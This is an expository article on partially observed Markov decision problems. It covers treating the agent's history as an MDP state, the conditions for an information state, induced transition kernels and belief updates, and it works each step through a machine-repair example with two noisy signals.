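# Matching strategies on information states to Markov strategies in partially observed decision problems

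## What are the model, the history and a strategy?

In a partially observed decision problem, an agent acts on a system over a series of stages without seeing the system's condition directly. For example, a physician treats a disease using symptoms and test results, and an engineer maintains a machine using inspection reports that are sometimes wrong. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives robot navigation and target tracking as further examples. Since no single observation settles what the condition is, older observations remain useful, and the agent may want to remember all of them. That record grows at every stage, and much of the theory is about replacing it with a shorter summary, called an information state.

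Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) prove a policy equivalence lemma for such summaries in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*. Roughly, if the summary is good enough, then for any way of acting on the full record there is a way of acting on the summary that earns the same expected reward. Stating this precisely requires a model of a system the agent sees, a model of a system it does not see, and a construction that turns the second kind of problem into the first.

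### The fully observed model

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of repeated choice when the agent sees the state of the system. Its parts are:

- a horizon $T$, the number of stages, numbered $t = 1, \dots, T$;
- for each stage, a finite set of possible states $X_t$ and a finite set of actions $U_t$;
- an initial distribution $\nu$, which gives the probability of each value of $X_1$;
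- a transition kernel $P$, where $P_t(x' \mid x, u)$ is the probability that the next state is $x'$ when the current state is $x$ and the agent takes action $u$;
- a reward function $r$, where $r_t(x, u)$ is what the agent earns at stage $t$ for taking $u$ in state $x$.

At each stage the agent sees $X_t$, picks $U_t$ and earns $r_t(X_t, U_t)$, and the next state then follows the probabilities in $P_t$. The word "Markov" refers to the kernel, which has no slot for earlier states or actions. Two runs of the system that arrive at the same state by different routes have the same prospects from there on. (Control theorists often write costs and minimise them. Changing the sign turns one convention into the other.)

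The list contains no rule for choosing actions. A textbook chapter from the University of Toronto emphasizes that decision rules and policies are not part of the model's definition, though they arise as soon as anyone uses the model. Here, "strategy" means what that chapter calls a policy, which is a rule that gives each action a probability at each stage, based on what the agent knows.

### The partially observed model

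In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the system has a state $S_t$ that is hidden from the agent. The initial state is drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and later states follow the transition probabilities $M(s' \mid s, u)$, as in an MDP. Before each decision, the agent receives a signal $Y_t$, whose probabilities $O(y \mid s)$ depend on the current hidden state. The reward $R(s, u)$ also depends on the hidden state.

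Whether the agent sees its rewards is a modelling choice, and it matters because a reward can reveal what the signals leave uncertain. Tang and colleagues adopt the convention that the agent observes a reward only if the reward is part of the signal.

Machine repair is a stock example in this field. In UC Santa Barbara's *Dynamic Programming Lecture #11*, a working machine fails with probability 1/3 in each period and the diagnosis is right three times in four. The arithmetic is easier for a machine that never wears out:

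- The machine is good or bad, with probability 1/2 each.
- Two signals arrive before the first decision. Each reads "good" or "bad" and is correct with probability 0.8, and given the machine's true condition their errors are independent.
- The agent then repairs the machine or leaves it alone. Repair makes the machine good, and it pays 3 if the machine was bad and −1 if it was good. Leaving the machine alone pays 0 and changes nothing.
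- A third signal, also correct with probability 0.8, reports on the machine as it now stands. The agent then makes its second and last decision, with the same two options and the same payments.

The agent does not see the payments. This is harmless in this example, because a payment for repair could only reveal the machine's condition before the repair, and by then the machine is good.

So $T = 2$, the hidden state is the machine's condition, and the two opening signals together make up $Y_1$, which has four possible values.

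### The history as a state

The agent's history at stage $t$ is everything it has observed and done so far, with nothing forgotten:

$$H_t = (Y_1, U_1, Y_2, \dots, U_{t-1}, Y_t).$$

The machine has four possible histories at the first decision and sixteen at the second, because each of the four can continue with either of two actions and either of two readings of the third signal.

The history meets every requirement for being the state of an MDP. The agent sees it, and it updates by appending, $H_{t+1} = (H_t, U_t, Y_{t+1})$, so the only uncertain part of the next history is the next signal. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 6* (2015) treats this equation as a dynamic system, with the history as state and the incoming signal as random disturbance. The remaining requirement, which needs an argument, is that the probability of that signal depends only on the current history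 and action. If it also depended on the strategy that the agent had followed to reach that history, there would be no fixed kernel.

Suppose the agent's strategy $g$ takes action $u$ after history $h$ with probability $g_t(u \mid h)$. The probability that the hidden states run through $s_1, \dots, s_t$ while the agent's history comes out as $h_t$ is

$$\mu(s_1)\, O(y_1 \mid s_1) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} g_k(u_k \mid h_k)\, M(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, u_k)\, O(y_{k+1} \mid s_{k+1}).$$

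The probability of the current hidden state given the history is this expression summed over the earlier hidden states, divided by its sum over all hidden states. The factors $g_k(u_k \mid h_k)$ do not depend on the hidden states, because the agent does not observe them, so they come out of both sums and cancel. The result is a distribution $b(s \mid h_t)$, called the belief, which is the same for every strategy that can produce $h_t$. Mahajan's lecture notes, *Introduction*, carry out this cancellation for deterministic strategies and call the result "extremely important". The same argument works for randomized strategies.

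Learning which action the agent just picked does not change the belief either. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) states the general fact that, given the history, the action is independent of the hidden state. This is because the agent chose using only the history and perhaps a coin toss, which does not depend on the machine's state.

With the belief in hand, the parts of the MDP on histories follow by averaging:

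$$\nu(h_1) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, O(y_1 \mid s), \qquad r_t(h, u) = \sum_s b(s \mid h)\, R(s, u),$$

$$P_t\big((h, u, y') \mid h, u\big) = \sum_{s} b(s \mid h) \sum_{s'} M(s' \mid s, u)\, O(y' \mid s').$$

The kernel gives probability zero to any next history that does not extend the current one by the action just taken. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) defines essentially the same kernel and reward and calls the resulting model a History-MDP.

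For example, a bad machine produces two "bad" signals with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and a good one with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Since the two conditions are equally likely at the start, the history (bad, bad) has initial probability 0.34, and the machine is then bad with probability $0.64/0.68 = 16/17$, about 0.94. The reward for repairing at this history is therefore $3 \cdot \tfrac{16}{17} - \tfrac{1}{17} = \tfrac{47}{17}$, about 2.76. If the agent leaves the machine alone, the third signal is "bad" with probability $\tfrac{16}{17} \cdot 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{17} \cdot 0.2 = \tfrac{13}{17}$, about 0.76. If it repairs the machine, that probability is 0.2. These numbers are entries in $r$ and $P$, and the entries for other histories are computed in the same way.

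A repair pays either 3 or −1, and 2.76 is the average payment given the history. Replacing each payment with its average given the history discards the spread of the payments but leaves the expected total unchanged, because averaging within each history and then over histories is the same as averaging over everything at once.

From here on, the full state $X_t$ of a partially observed problem is the agent's history $H_t$, and the hidden state $S_t$ appears only in the formulas for $P$ and $r$. Hauskrecht calls the history, together with the starting probabilities, the "complete information state", and notes that a POMDP can always be converted into an MDP by using it as the state.

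### What a Markov strategy may use

A Markov strategy, written $g$, uses only the current state and the stage number. At stage $t$, it chooses action $u$ with probability $g_t(u \mid x)$ when the state is $x$. The term is misleading in partially observed problems, where "the state" sounds like the condition of the machine. According to the UC Santa Barbara slides, nobody can implement a rule that uses the machine's true condition, because nobody ever knows that condition.

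Strategies that see the hidden state can still serve as a benchmark. *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses them only to put a lower bound on the cost that a real agent must incur. In the machine example, an agent that could see the state would repair exactly when the machine is bad and earn $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3 = 1.5$ on average, so no strategy based on signals can earn more.

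A Markov strategy on histories chooses each action based on everything the agent remembers. In a general MDP, strategies that use the whole past form a larger class than strategies that use only $X_t$, but a theorem in Mahajan's *MDP Theory* shows that the best achievable result is the same for both. When $X_t$ is the history, the two classes are identical, because $X_t$ already contains $X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}$ and all the actions in between. The Markov strategies on histories are therefore exactly the strategies the agent can carry out.

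Strategies can also be deterministic or randomised. A deterministic strategy assigns one action to each state, so $g_t(u \mid x)$ is always 0 or 1. A randomised strategy may spread the probability over several actions, for example by repairing with probability 0.3 after mixed signals, using a fresh random draw each time. The machine has 20 histories over its two stages and two possible actions at each history, so there are $2^{20}$ deterministic strategies, a little over a million, and a continuum of randomised ones.

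*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites proofs that deterministic strategies on histories are enough to maximise expected reward. Randomised strategies still matter here because an agent may merge two histories on which a deterministic strategy $g$ acts differently. The agent can then reproduce $g$ only on average, by randomising between the two actions.

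### Why probabilities need a strategy

The description of the machine does not determine the probability that the third signal reads "good". That probability is 0.8 if the agent always repairs at the first decision and 0.5 if it never does. The model gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, but not the probabilities of the actions. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) states that the environment gives the probabilities of everything except the actions, the policy gives those of the actions, and the two together determine all the rest.

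For a finite horizon, the way they do so is plain multiplication. Under strategy $g$, the probability of a complete run is

$$\mathbb{P}^g(x_1, u_1, \dots, x_T, u_T) = \nu(x_1)\, g_1(u_1 \mid x_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P_{t-1}(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, u_{t-1})\, g_t(u_t \mid x_t).$$

The superscript is there because a different $g$ gives different numbers. With infinitely many stages the product never ends, and authors appeal to a theorem of Ionescu Tulcea, as *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) does, to obtain one and only one probability distribution over infinite runs for each strategy and starting distribution. The expected total reward of a strategy is then

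$$J(g) = \mathbb{E}^g\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(X_t, U_t)\Big].$$

The initial distribution is the same for every strategy, and so is the kernel because of the cancellation above, so neither needs a superscript. If the agent never repairs, histories that contain a repair have probability zero, and a probability conditional on such a history is 0/0. Tang and colleagues adopt the usual convention that writing a conditional probability assumes the condition has positive probability under the strategy in question.

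### The cost of remembering everything

Taking the history as the state makes every partially observed problem fully observed, but it also makes the state space large. If the machine ran for twenty stages, with one more signal before each new decision, the agent would face $4^{20}$ possible histories at the last stage, about 1.1 trillion. A strategy on histories has to specify what to do after each of them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that such strategies can grow exponentially with the horizon, and that the belief is an adequate summary of the history. Kara and Yüksel (2024) note in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* that it is a standard result for finite horizons that an optimal strategy needs only the belief.

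That settles what the best strategy needs, but not what is lost when an agent keeps only a summary of its history and someone already has a particular strategy $g$ for it, which may be far from the best. Suppose a workshop's routine is to repair the machine after (good, bad) and leave it alone after (bad, good), on the theory that the later signal counts for more. An agent that has kept only the number of "bad" signals cannot follow this routine, since both histories contain exactly one. The agent can do something else instead, but it is not yet clear whether that earns as much, or whether the machine and the signals then behave as they would have under the routine.

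## What makes a summary of the past an information state?

An agent that replaces its history with a summary treats histories that share a summary as identical. This does no harm if those histories have the same prospects, and the definition of an information state makes this condition precise.

### The two conditions

Let $K_t = \Psi_t(X_t)$ be the summary at stage $t$, where $\Psi_t$ is a fixed function of the full state. Tang and colleagues, following a 2016 paper by Mahajan and Mannan, call $K$ an information state if there are functions $P^K_t$ and $r^K_t$ such that, for every stage $t$, full state $x$ and action $u$,

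$$\mathbb{P}(K_{t+1} = k' \mid X_t = x, U_t = u) = P^K_t(k' \mid \Psi_t(x), u) \qquad \text{(transition condition)},$$

$$r_t(x, u) = r^K_t(\Psi_t(x), u) \qquad \text{(reward condition)}.$$

The left side of the transition condition is the sum of $P_t(x' \mid x, u)$ over all next full states $x'$ whose summary is $k'$. At the last stage there is no next summary, so only the reward condition applies.

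For every action the agent can take, any two full states with the same summary must give the same expected reward and the same probability of each value of the next summary.

The reward condition rules out merging two histories if some action has a different expected reward after each. Suppose the agent remembers nothing, so that $K$ has a single value at every stage. The transition condition holds because the next value is certain. But the expected reward for repairing the machine is 47/17 after (bad, bad) and −13/17 after (good, good), so the reward condition fails.

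The transition condition rules out discarding information that doesn't affect the current reward but will matter later. If the example were changed so that both actions at stage 1 gave a reward of 0 and left the machine as it is, the agent could discard the two opening signals without violating the reward condition at that stage. But at stage 2 the summary must distinguish three "bad" signals from every other record, because repair yields the highest reward there. That record can follow (bad, bad) but not (good, good), so two histories with the same summary at stage 1 give different probabilities for the summary at stage 2.

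A summary must not bring back a detail that it left out earlier. Let $K_1$ be the number of "bad" signals and $K_2$ the complete history. All the rewards depend on $K$ alone, but the histories (good, bad) and (bad, good) give the same $K_1$ and lead to different values of $K_2$, because $K_2$ records the order of the signals. So adding detail at one stage can stop a summary from being an information state, even if it was one without that detail.

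Both conditions cover every action, including those the agent never takes. An agent that never repairs earns 0 after every history, so it would not need to remember anything. But the definition refers only to $P$ and $r$, not to any strategy, so a single $\Psi$ works for all strategies, including the workshop's routine.

### An easier test

The transition condition can be awkward to check directly, because it involves all the next histories that share a summary. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, and Mahajan's *Introduction* give a test that looks only at the next signal. It has two parts:

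- **Update.** The agent can compute the next summary from the current one, the action and the new signal: $K_{t+1} = \varphi_t(K_t, U_t, Y_{t+1})$ for some function $\varphi_t$.
- **Signal prediction.** The probability of the next signal depends on the history only through the summary: $\mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} = y \mid H_t = h, U_t = u) = q_t(y \mid \Psi_t(h), u)$ for some function $q_t$.

Together these imply the transition condition. To see this, fix a history $h$ and an action $u$. By the update rule, the next summary is $k'$ exactly when the next signal is some $y$ with $\varphi_t(\Psi_t(h), u, y) = k'$. Adding up the probabilities of those signals gives

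$$\mathbb{P}(K_{t+1} = k' \mid h, u) = \sum_{y:\ \varphi_t(\Psi_t(h), u, y) = k'} \mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} = y \mid h, u) = \sum_{y:\ \varphi_t(\Psi_t(h), u, y) = k'} q_t(y \mid \Psi_t(h), u).$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $\Psi_t(h)$, so the transition condition holds. The reward condition still requires a separate check.

The converse is false, because an information state need not predict the next observation. Subramanian and colleagues show this with a fully observed system whose state has two components. The components evolve independently given the action, and only one affects the reward. That component is an information state by itself, but it does not predict the other component, which is part of the next observation. In the workshop, this would happen if every inspection report also included the outdoor temperature, and the temperature were unrelated to the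 machine. The agent could ignore the temperature, even though it then could not predict everything in the next report.

The update rule can fail too. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin toss before each of two decisions. The first decision has no consequences, and the second pays 1 if the agent says correctly whether the two tosses matched. Let $K_1$ be constant and let $K_2$ record whether the tosses matched. The reward condition holds, and so does the transition condition, because a match has probability 1/2 whatever the first toss was, so $K$ is an information state. But an agent that stored only $K_1$ cannot work out $K_2$ after the second toss, because it no longer knows the first. The two conditions ensure that $K$ is enough to decide on, but an agent that discards its history and keeps only $K$ also needs the update rule.

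### Checking some examples

If $K_t$ is the full history $H_t$, both conditions hold with $P^K = P$ and $r^K = r$, because the kernel on histories does not depend on the agent's strategy, as shown earlier.

The **belief** is an information state. The formulas for $r$ and $P$ on histories depend on the current history only through the belief, so the reward condition holds and the belief is enough to predict the next signal. Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old one, the action and the signal. The history and the belief qualify in every partially observed problem, while the other summaries qualify only when the model has special features.

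**The linear-Gaussian problem.** Here the hidden state and the signals are vectors of real numbers, with

$$S_{t+1} = A S_t + B U_t + W_t, \qquad Y_t = C S_t + N_t,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed matrices, the noises $W_t$ and $N_t$ are independent and normally distributed, and so is the initial state. The belief is then always a normal distribution, so its mean $m_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ describe it completely. Accordingly, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, give the conditional mean and covariance as the information state. With the usual quadratic cost $S_t^\top Q S_t + U_t^\top R U_t$, the expected cost of action $u$ is

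$$m_t^\top Q m_t + \operatorname{tr}(Q \Sigma_t) + u^\top R u,$$

so the reward condition holds. The next signal is normal with mean $C(A m_t + B u)$ and a covariance that depends only on $\Sigma_t$, and the Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator for such systems, updates the mean and covariance from the new signal.

Subramanian and colleagues list the mean alone as the information state for this problem. The two accounts agree, because the covariance $\Sigma_t$ does not depend on what the agent sees or does, so the agent can look it up from the stage number $t$. For example, if a quantity is initially normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent reads it with an error of variance 1, then a reading of $y$ changes the mean to $y/2$ and the variance to 1/2, whatever the value of $y$.

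**Delayed observation.** Suppose the agent sees the system's state exactly, but $\delta$ stages late. At stage $t$ it has just learned $S_{t-\delta}$, and it remembers its own actions since then. Let

$$K_t = (S_{t-\delta}, U_{t-\delta}, \dots, U_{t-1}).$$

The summary $K_t$ must include the last $\delta$ actions as well as $S_{t-\delta}$, since a report that the machine was broken three days ago means little if the agent repaired it yesterday. States before $S_{t-\delta}$ add nothing, because the system is Markov. Running the transition probabilities $M$ forward from $S_{t-\delta}$ through the $\delta$ actions gives the distribution of the present state, and with it the expected reward. The next observation is $S_{t+1-\delta}$, whose distribution is $M(\,\cdot \mid S_{t-\delta}, U_{t-\delta})$. To update the summary, the agent replaces $S_{t-\delta}$ with this observation, drops the oldest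 action and appends the latest. With two conditions, two actions and a delay of three stages, $K_t$ has 16 possible values however long the run, while the number of possible histories could be about 69 billion by stage 20.

In 2008, Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith's *Information State for Markov Decision Processes with Network Delays* extended this to networks of subsystems that affect one another with delays and report to a central controller with further delays. The controller then needs a few past states of each subsystem, not just the last one it saw, because an old state of one subsystem may not yet have affected a neighbour. The number of past states it needs depends on the network and the delays and does not grow with time.

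**Occasional inspection.** Subramanian and colleagues also describe a machine that wears out at random and whose condition the agent learns only by stopping it for inspection. An information state for this problem is the machine's condition after the last inspection and any repair, plus the time since then. The belief is also an information state, but the agent needs the wear probabilities to compute it. The agent can track the last known condition and the elapsed time without knowing those probabilities.

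**The machine with two opening signals.** Before the first decision, let $D$ be the number of "bad" signals minus the number of "good" ones. Each "bad" signal multiplies the odds that the machine is bad by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each "good" signal divides them by 4, so after the opening signals the odds are $4^D$ to 1. This gives:

| $D$ | Histories | Probability that the machine is bad | Expected reward for repair | Probability that the third signal is "bad" if the agent leaves the machine alone |
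|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (bad, bad) | 16/17 | 47/17 | 13/17 |
| 0 | (good, bad), (bad, good) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −2 | (good, good) | 1/17 | −13/17 | 4/17 |

Leaving the machine alone always gives a reward of 0, and after a repair the third signal is "bad" with probability 0.2 in every row. So $D$ determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next signal for both actions. Because there are only two opening signals, $D$ carries the same information as the number of them that are "bad".

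To finish the check, we need a summary for the second decision. Let $K_2$ be the updated difference if the agent left the machine alone, and the label "repaired" otherwise. The agent can compute $K_2$ from $D$, its action and the third signal, so the transition condition holds. The reward condition also holds at stage 2, because the odds are again $4^{K_2}$ to 1 for an untouched machine, and a repaired machine is certainly good.

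The separate label is necessary because the plain difference doesn't show whether the machine has been repaired. Three "bad" signals on an untouched machine give a difference of 3, and so do two "bad" signals followed by a repair and another "bad" signal. In the first case, a repair earns 191/65 on average, or about 2.94. In the second, the machine is already good and the third signal was wrong, so another repair earns −1.

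### Coarser than the belief

As these examples show, the same problem can have several information states. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) likewise notes that a sufficient state, its closely related notion, "need not be unique or minimal". In some problems, a summary smaller than the belief is enough.

Suppose a clock gains or loses one minute each day with equal probability. Each day the agent sees the error, pays a cost equal to its size, and can either reset the clock to the right time for a fee or leave it alone. The agent's belief puts all its probability on the true error, so it distinguishes a clock that is three minutes fast from one that is three minutes slow. But the size of the error alone is an information state. Whether the clock is three minutes fast or slow, today's cost is the same, and if the agent does not reset it, tomorrow's error is two or four minutes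 with probability 1/2 each. This problem is an example of what Subramanian and colleagues list as even MDPs, in which flipping the sign of the state leaves the rewards unchanged and changes the distribution of the next state only by flipping its sign.

The rewards determine how much of the past an agent can forget. If the reward were always zero, a summary that kept nothing from the past would be an information state, however complicated the system.

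A finite model always has a coarsest information state, which we can construct backwards from the last stage. At stage $T$, we group two full states together if every action gives the same reward in both. At each earlier stage, we also require every action to have the same probability of reaching each next-stage group from both states. These groups satisfy the two conditions by construction.

No information state can merge two of the groups. This is true at stage $T$ because of the reward condition. Suppose it is true at stage $t+1$, and take two full states with the same summary at stage $t$. They have the same rewards and the same probability of each next summary. Each next summary lies inside a single group, so by adding up the probabilities we find that the two states also have the same probability of reaching each next group. They are therefore in the same group at stage $t$. Such groupings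 are closely related to bisimulation in computer science.

For the machine, the construction replaces the 20 histories with three groups at the first decision and five at the second. Each group corresponds to one value of $K$ above and contains exactly the histories that share a belief. So in this example, no summary coarser than the belief is an information state.

In statistics, a sufficient summary is called "minimal sufficient" if it can be computed from any other sufficient summary (*Sufficient Statistics*). The coarsest information state can likewise be computed from any other information state. Some authors include a similar requirement in their definition of "state". *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* describes the state as all the information that is "necessary and sufficient" to compute costs, constraints and transitions. By that standard, the full history is usually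 not a state, because it contains information the agent does not need. The two conditions for an information state require only sufficiency.

### Where the definition comes from

The idea draws on both the engineering notion of a state and the statistical notion of a sufficient statistic. Mahajan (2019), in *Information state (and its approximations) for stochastic control*, starts with the engineering notion, using work by Nerode from 1958. In a deterministic system, two histories of inputs are equivalent if every sequence of future inputs produces the same outputs after both, and a state is a class of equivalent histories. For random systems, Mahajan replaces "the same outputs" with "the same probabilities of outputs". For an agent that cares only about reward, it is enough for the summary to predict the expected reward and its own next value, which are the two conditions above.

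In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown parameter $\theta$. According to the factorisation theorem in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sufficient statistic*, a summary $D$ is sufficient when the probability of the data $\omega$ has the form $g_\theta(D(\omega))\, h(\omega)$, where $h$ does not involve $\theta$. The machine's opening signals have probability $0.16 \cdot 2^{D}$ if the machine is bad and $0.16 \cdot 2^{-D}$ if it is good, so $D$ is a sufficient statistic for its condition in this older sense too. The two notions differ in the clock example, where an information state can omit the sign of the clock's error but a statistician estimating the error would want to keep it.

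Control theory has used such statistics since the mid-1960s. Subramanian and colleagues credit Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) with the insight that a partially observed problem becomes fully observed when the belief serves as the state. The belief is only one summary, and a general definition is needed to determine which others could also serve as the state. Striebel gave one in *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* (1965) for systems with a model of the hidden state. Subramanian and colleagues drop the hidden state and treat the system as a black box that turns actions and random disturbances into observations and rewards.

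Tang and colleagues group Striebel's work with that of Shiryaev (1964) and Hinderer (1970). All three writers called a summary a "sufficient statistic" if it lets an agent act optimally without the rest of its history, and they turned the partially observed problem into a fully observed one with the statistic as its state. Yuškevič's *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information* (1976) does this for very general state and action spaces. Bertsekas and Shreve devote a chapter of *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978) to the reduction, and they use the conditional distribution of the state and the identity mappings (here called the belief and the full history) to show that statistics sufficient for control exist.

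Authors have not always meant the same thing by "information state". According to Subramanian and colleagues, Kwakernaak proposed an informal definition for adaptive control in 1965, and Bohlin in 1970 and Davis and Varaiya in 1972 gave formal ones for linear systems. Kumar and Varaiya's 1986 textbook defines an information state as a compression of the history that the agent can update recursively. Taken literally, this definition neither implies the two conditions nor follows from them. A constant summary meets the definition, but it can fail the conditions because an agent with no memory may repair the wrong machines. The summary in the coin-toss example satisfies both conditions even though the agent cannot update it recursively.

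Other definitions require more. Adlakha and colleagues require the summary to be Markov and to give the expected reward. They also require the summaries and actions so far to give the hidden state the same probabilities as the full history does. If the outdoor temperature is part of the hidden state, a summary that leaves it out fails this requirement even when the temperature has no effect on the machine or the payments. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) defines sufficiency relative to whichever function of the history and strategy one wants to preserve, so a summary may be sufficient for one function and not for another.

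Mahajan and Mannan stated the two conditions in 2016 and asserted without proof that an agent can find an optimal strategy by dynamic programming on any summary that meets them. Subramanian and colleagues proved this in 2022.

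## How does an information state get its own transition probabilities?

An agent that knows $\nu$, $P$ and $r$ can compute the corresponding quantities for an information state $K$ by adding up probabilities. These quantities define a second, usually smaller, decision process whose state is $K$.

### The induced model

The initial distribution of $K$ adds up $\nu$ over the full states that share a value of $K$:

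$$\nu^K(k) = \sum_{x:\ \Psi_1(x) = k} \nu(x).$$

For the kernel, take any full state $x$ whose summary is $k$, and add up the probabilities of all the next full states whose summary is $k'$:

$$P^K_t(k' \mid k, u) = \sum_{x':\ \Psi_{t+1}(x') = k'} P_t(x' \mid x, u).$$

Only the right-hand side contains a particular $x$. With an arbitrary summary, another $x$ with the same summary could give a different sum, but the transition condition rules this out. Likewise, $r^K_t(k, u) = r_t(x, u)$ for any $x$ with summary $k$, since the reward condition ensures that every such $x$ gives the same value.

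Every next full state has exactly one summary, so the entries of $P^K$ for a given $k$ and $u$ sum to 1, and so do those of $\nu^K$. Tang and colleagues conclude that $(\nu^K, P^K, r^K)$ is a new MDP.

For the machine with two opening signals, where $D$ is the number of "bad" signals minus the number of "good" ones, the induced model at the first decision is:

| $D$ | Initial probability | $K_2$ if the agent leaves the machine alone | $K_2$ if the agent repairs it |
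|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 3 with probability 13/17, 1 with probability 4/17 | "repaired" |
| 0 | 0.32 | 1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each | "repaired" |
| −2 | 0.34 | −1 with probability 4/17, −3 with probability 13/17 | "repaired" |

The 0.32 is the sum of the probabilities of the histories (good, bad) and (bad, good), which are 0.16 each. The label "repaired" has probability 1 because it covers both possible next histories, one in which the third signal is "bad" (probability 0.2) and one in which it is "good" (0.8). At the second decision, a repair earns 191/65 on average when $K_2 = 3$, 2.2 when $K_2 = 1$, −0.2 when $K_2 = -1$, −61/65 when $K_2 = -3$, and −1 when the agent has already repaired the machine.

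An agent can plan using only these numbers. Working backwards, it should repair at the second decision only if $K_2$ is 3 or 1. At the first decision with $D = 0$, an immediate repair earns 1 and leaves nothing to gain later, while waiting earns $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2.2 = 1.1$, so the agent should wait for the third signal. With $D = 2$, the two options tie at 47/17 because delay carries no penalty here and a repair is still worthwhile after any third signal. With $D = -2$, the agent should never repair. The best expected total is therefore $0.34 \cdot \tfrac{47}{17} + 0.32 \cdot 1.1 = 1.292$, compared with 1.5 for an agent that could see the machine's condition. Mahajan's *Introduction* proves that optimal values computed on an information state equal those computed on full histories, so no strategy on the 20 histories has a higher expected total.

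### Does $K$ really follow this kernel?

So far $P^K$ is only a table of numbers. To be the kernel of $K$, it must also describe how $K$ moves when an agent acts in the original problem, including an agent whose strategy $g$ uses details that $K$ omits. Fix values $k_1, \dots, k_t$ of the summary and actions $u_1, \dots, u_t$ that have positive probability together under $g$. Given the current full state and action, the next full state does not depend on anything earlier, so

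$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_{t+1} = k' \mid k_{1:t}, u_{1:t}) = \sum_{x} \mathbb{P}^g(X_t = x \mid k_{1:t}, u_{1:t}) \sum_{x':\ \Psi_{t+1}(x') = k'} P_t(x' \mid x, u_t).$$

This is a weighted average of the inner sums. The weights depend on $g$ and on the path so far, but only full states with summary $k_t$ have positive weight, and for all of those the inner sum is $P^K_t(k' \mid k_t, u_t)$. The average therefore equals $P^K_t(k' \mid k_t, u_t)$ whatever the weights. So the next summary follows $P^K$ under every strategy, and earlier summaries and actions don't change its distribution once $k_t$ and $u_t$ are known.

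We also have to condition on the action. Suppose the machine problem has a third decision, and the agent waits at the first decision and repairs at the second only if both opening signals were "bad". The value $K_2 = 1$ can arise from $D = 2$ followed by a "good" signal, in which case this agent repairs, or from $D = 0$ followed by a "bad" one, in which case it does not. The distribution of $K_3$ given $K_2 = 1$ therefore still depends on $K_1$, unless we also condition on the action. Kara and Yüksel make the same point about beliefs, which form a Markov process without control but may not when the agent's choices depend arbitrarily on past signals.

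### The belief update

When $K$ is the belief, the agent can compute the next belief in three steps. Let $b(s)$ be the current probability of hidden state $s$, $u$ the action, and $y'$ the new signal.

1. **Predict.** Move the belief forward through the transition probabilities: $\bar b(s') = \sum_s M(s' \mid s, u)\, b(s)$.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each predicted probability by the likelihood of the signal, which gives $O(y' \mid s')\, \bar b(s')$.
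3. **Normalise.** Divide by the total, $q(y' \mid b, u) = \sum_{s'} O(y' \mid s')\, \bar b(s')$, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Write $\varphi(b, u, y')$ for the resulting belief. The total in step 3 is the probability of the signal given the current belief and action, so the same number that normalises the new belief also says how likely the agent is to arrive at it. The induced kernel and reward are

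$$P^K(b' \mid b, u) = \sum_{y':\ \varphi(b, u, y') = b'} q(y' \mid b, u), \qquad r^K(b, u) = \sum_s b(s)\, R(s, u).$$

Suppose the machine is bad with probability 0.5 and the agent leaves it alone. The predicted probability that it is bad is still 0.5, because nothing changes the machine. A "bad" signal has weight $0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$ for a bad machine and $0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.1$ for a good one, so its probability is 0.5 and the new belief is $0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8$. By symmetry, a "good" signal also has probability 0.5 and gives a belief of 0.2. If the agent repairs the machine instead, the predicted probability that it is bad is 0, and the belief is 0 after either signal. Therefore $P^K(0 \mid 0.5, \text{repair}) = 1$, even though the "bad" and "good" signals have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

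The prediction step matters more when the machine can wear out. In the UC Santa Barbara version, the failure probability is 1/3 and diagnoses are right three times in four. A machine known to be working now therefore has a predicted probability of 1/3 of being bad one period later. A "bad" diagnosis then has probability $\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{5}{12}$ and raises the belief to 3/5, while a "good" one has probability 7/12 and lowers it to 1/7. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new beliefs average to 1/3, which is the prediction. This happens in every model, because summing over the signals in step 2 gives back $\bar b(s')$, so the expected change in belief from seeing the signal is zero.

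Some signals, such as those from an alarm or a threshold sensor, report only which region the hidden state lies in. Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa (2026) derive the update for this case in *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations*. The likelihood is 1 inside the reported region and 0 outside it, so weighting discards the part of the prediction outside the region. Errorless signals like these can also have probability zero, for example a "bad" report from a perfect sensor just after a repair. Step 3 would then divide 0 by 0. Díaz-Infante Velasco and colleagues instead use an arbitrary fixed distribution as the new belief. They show that the choice does not affect any transition probability or expected cost, because the agent almost surely never receives such a signal.

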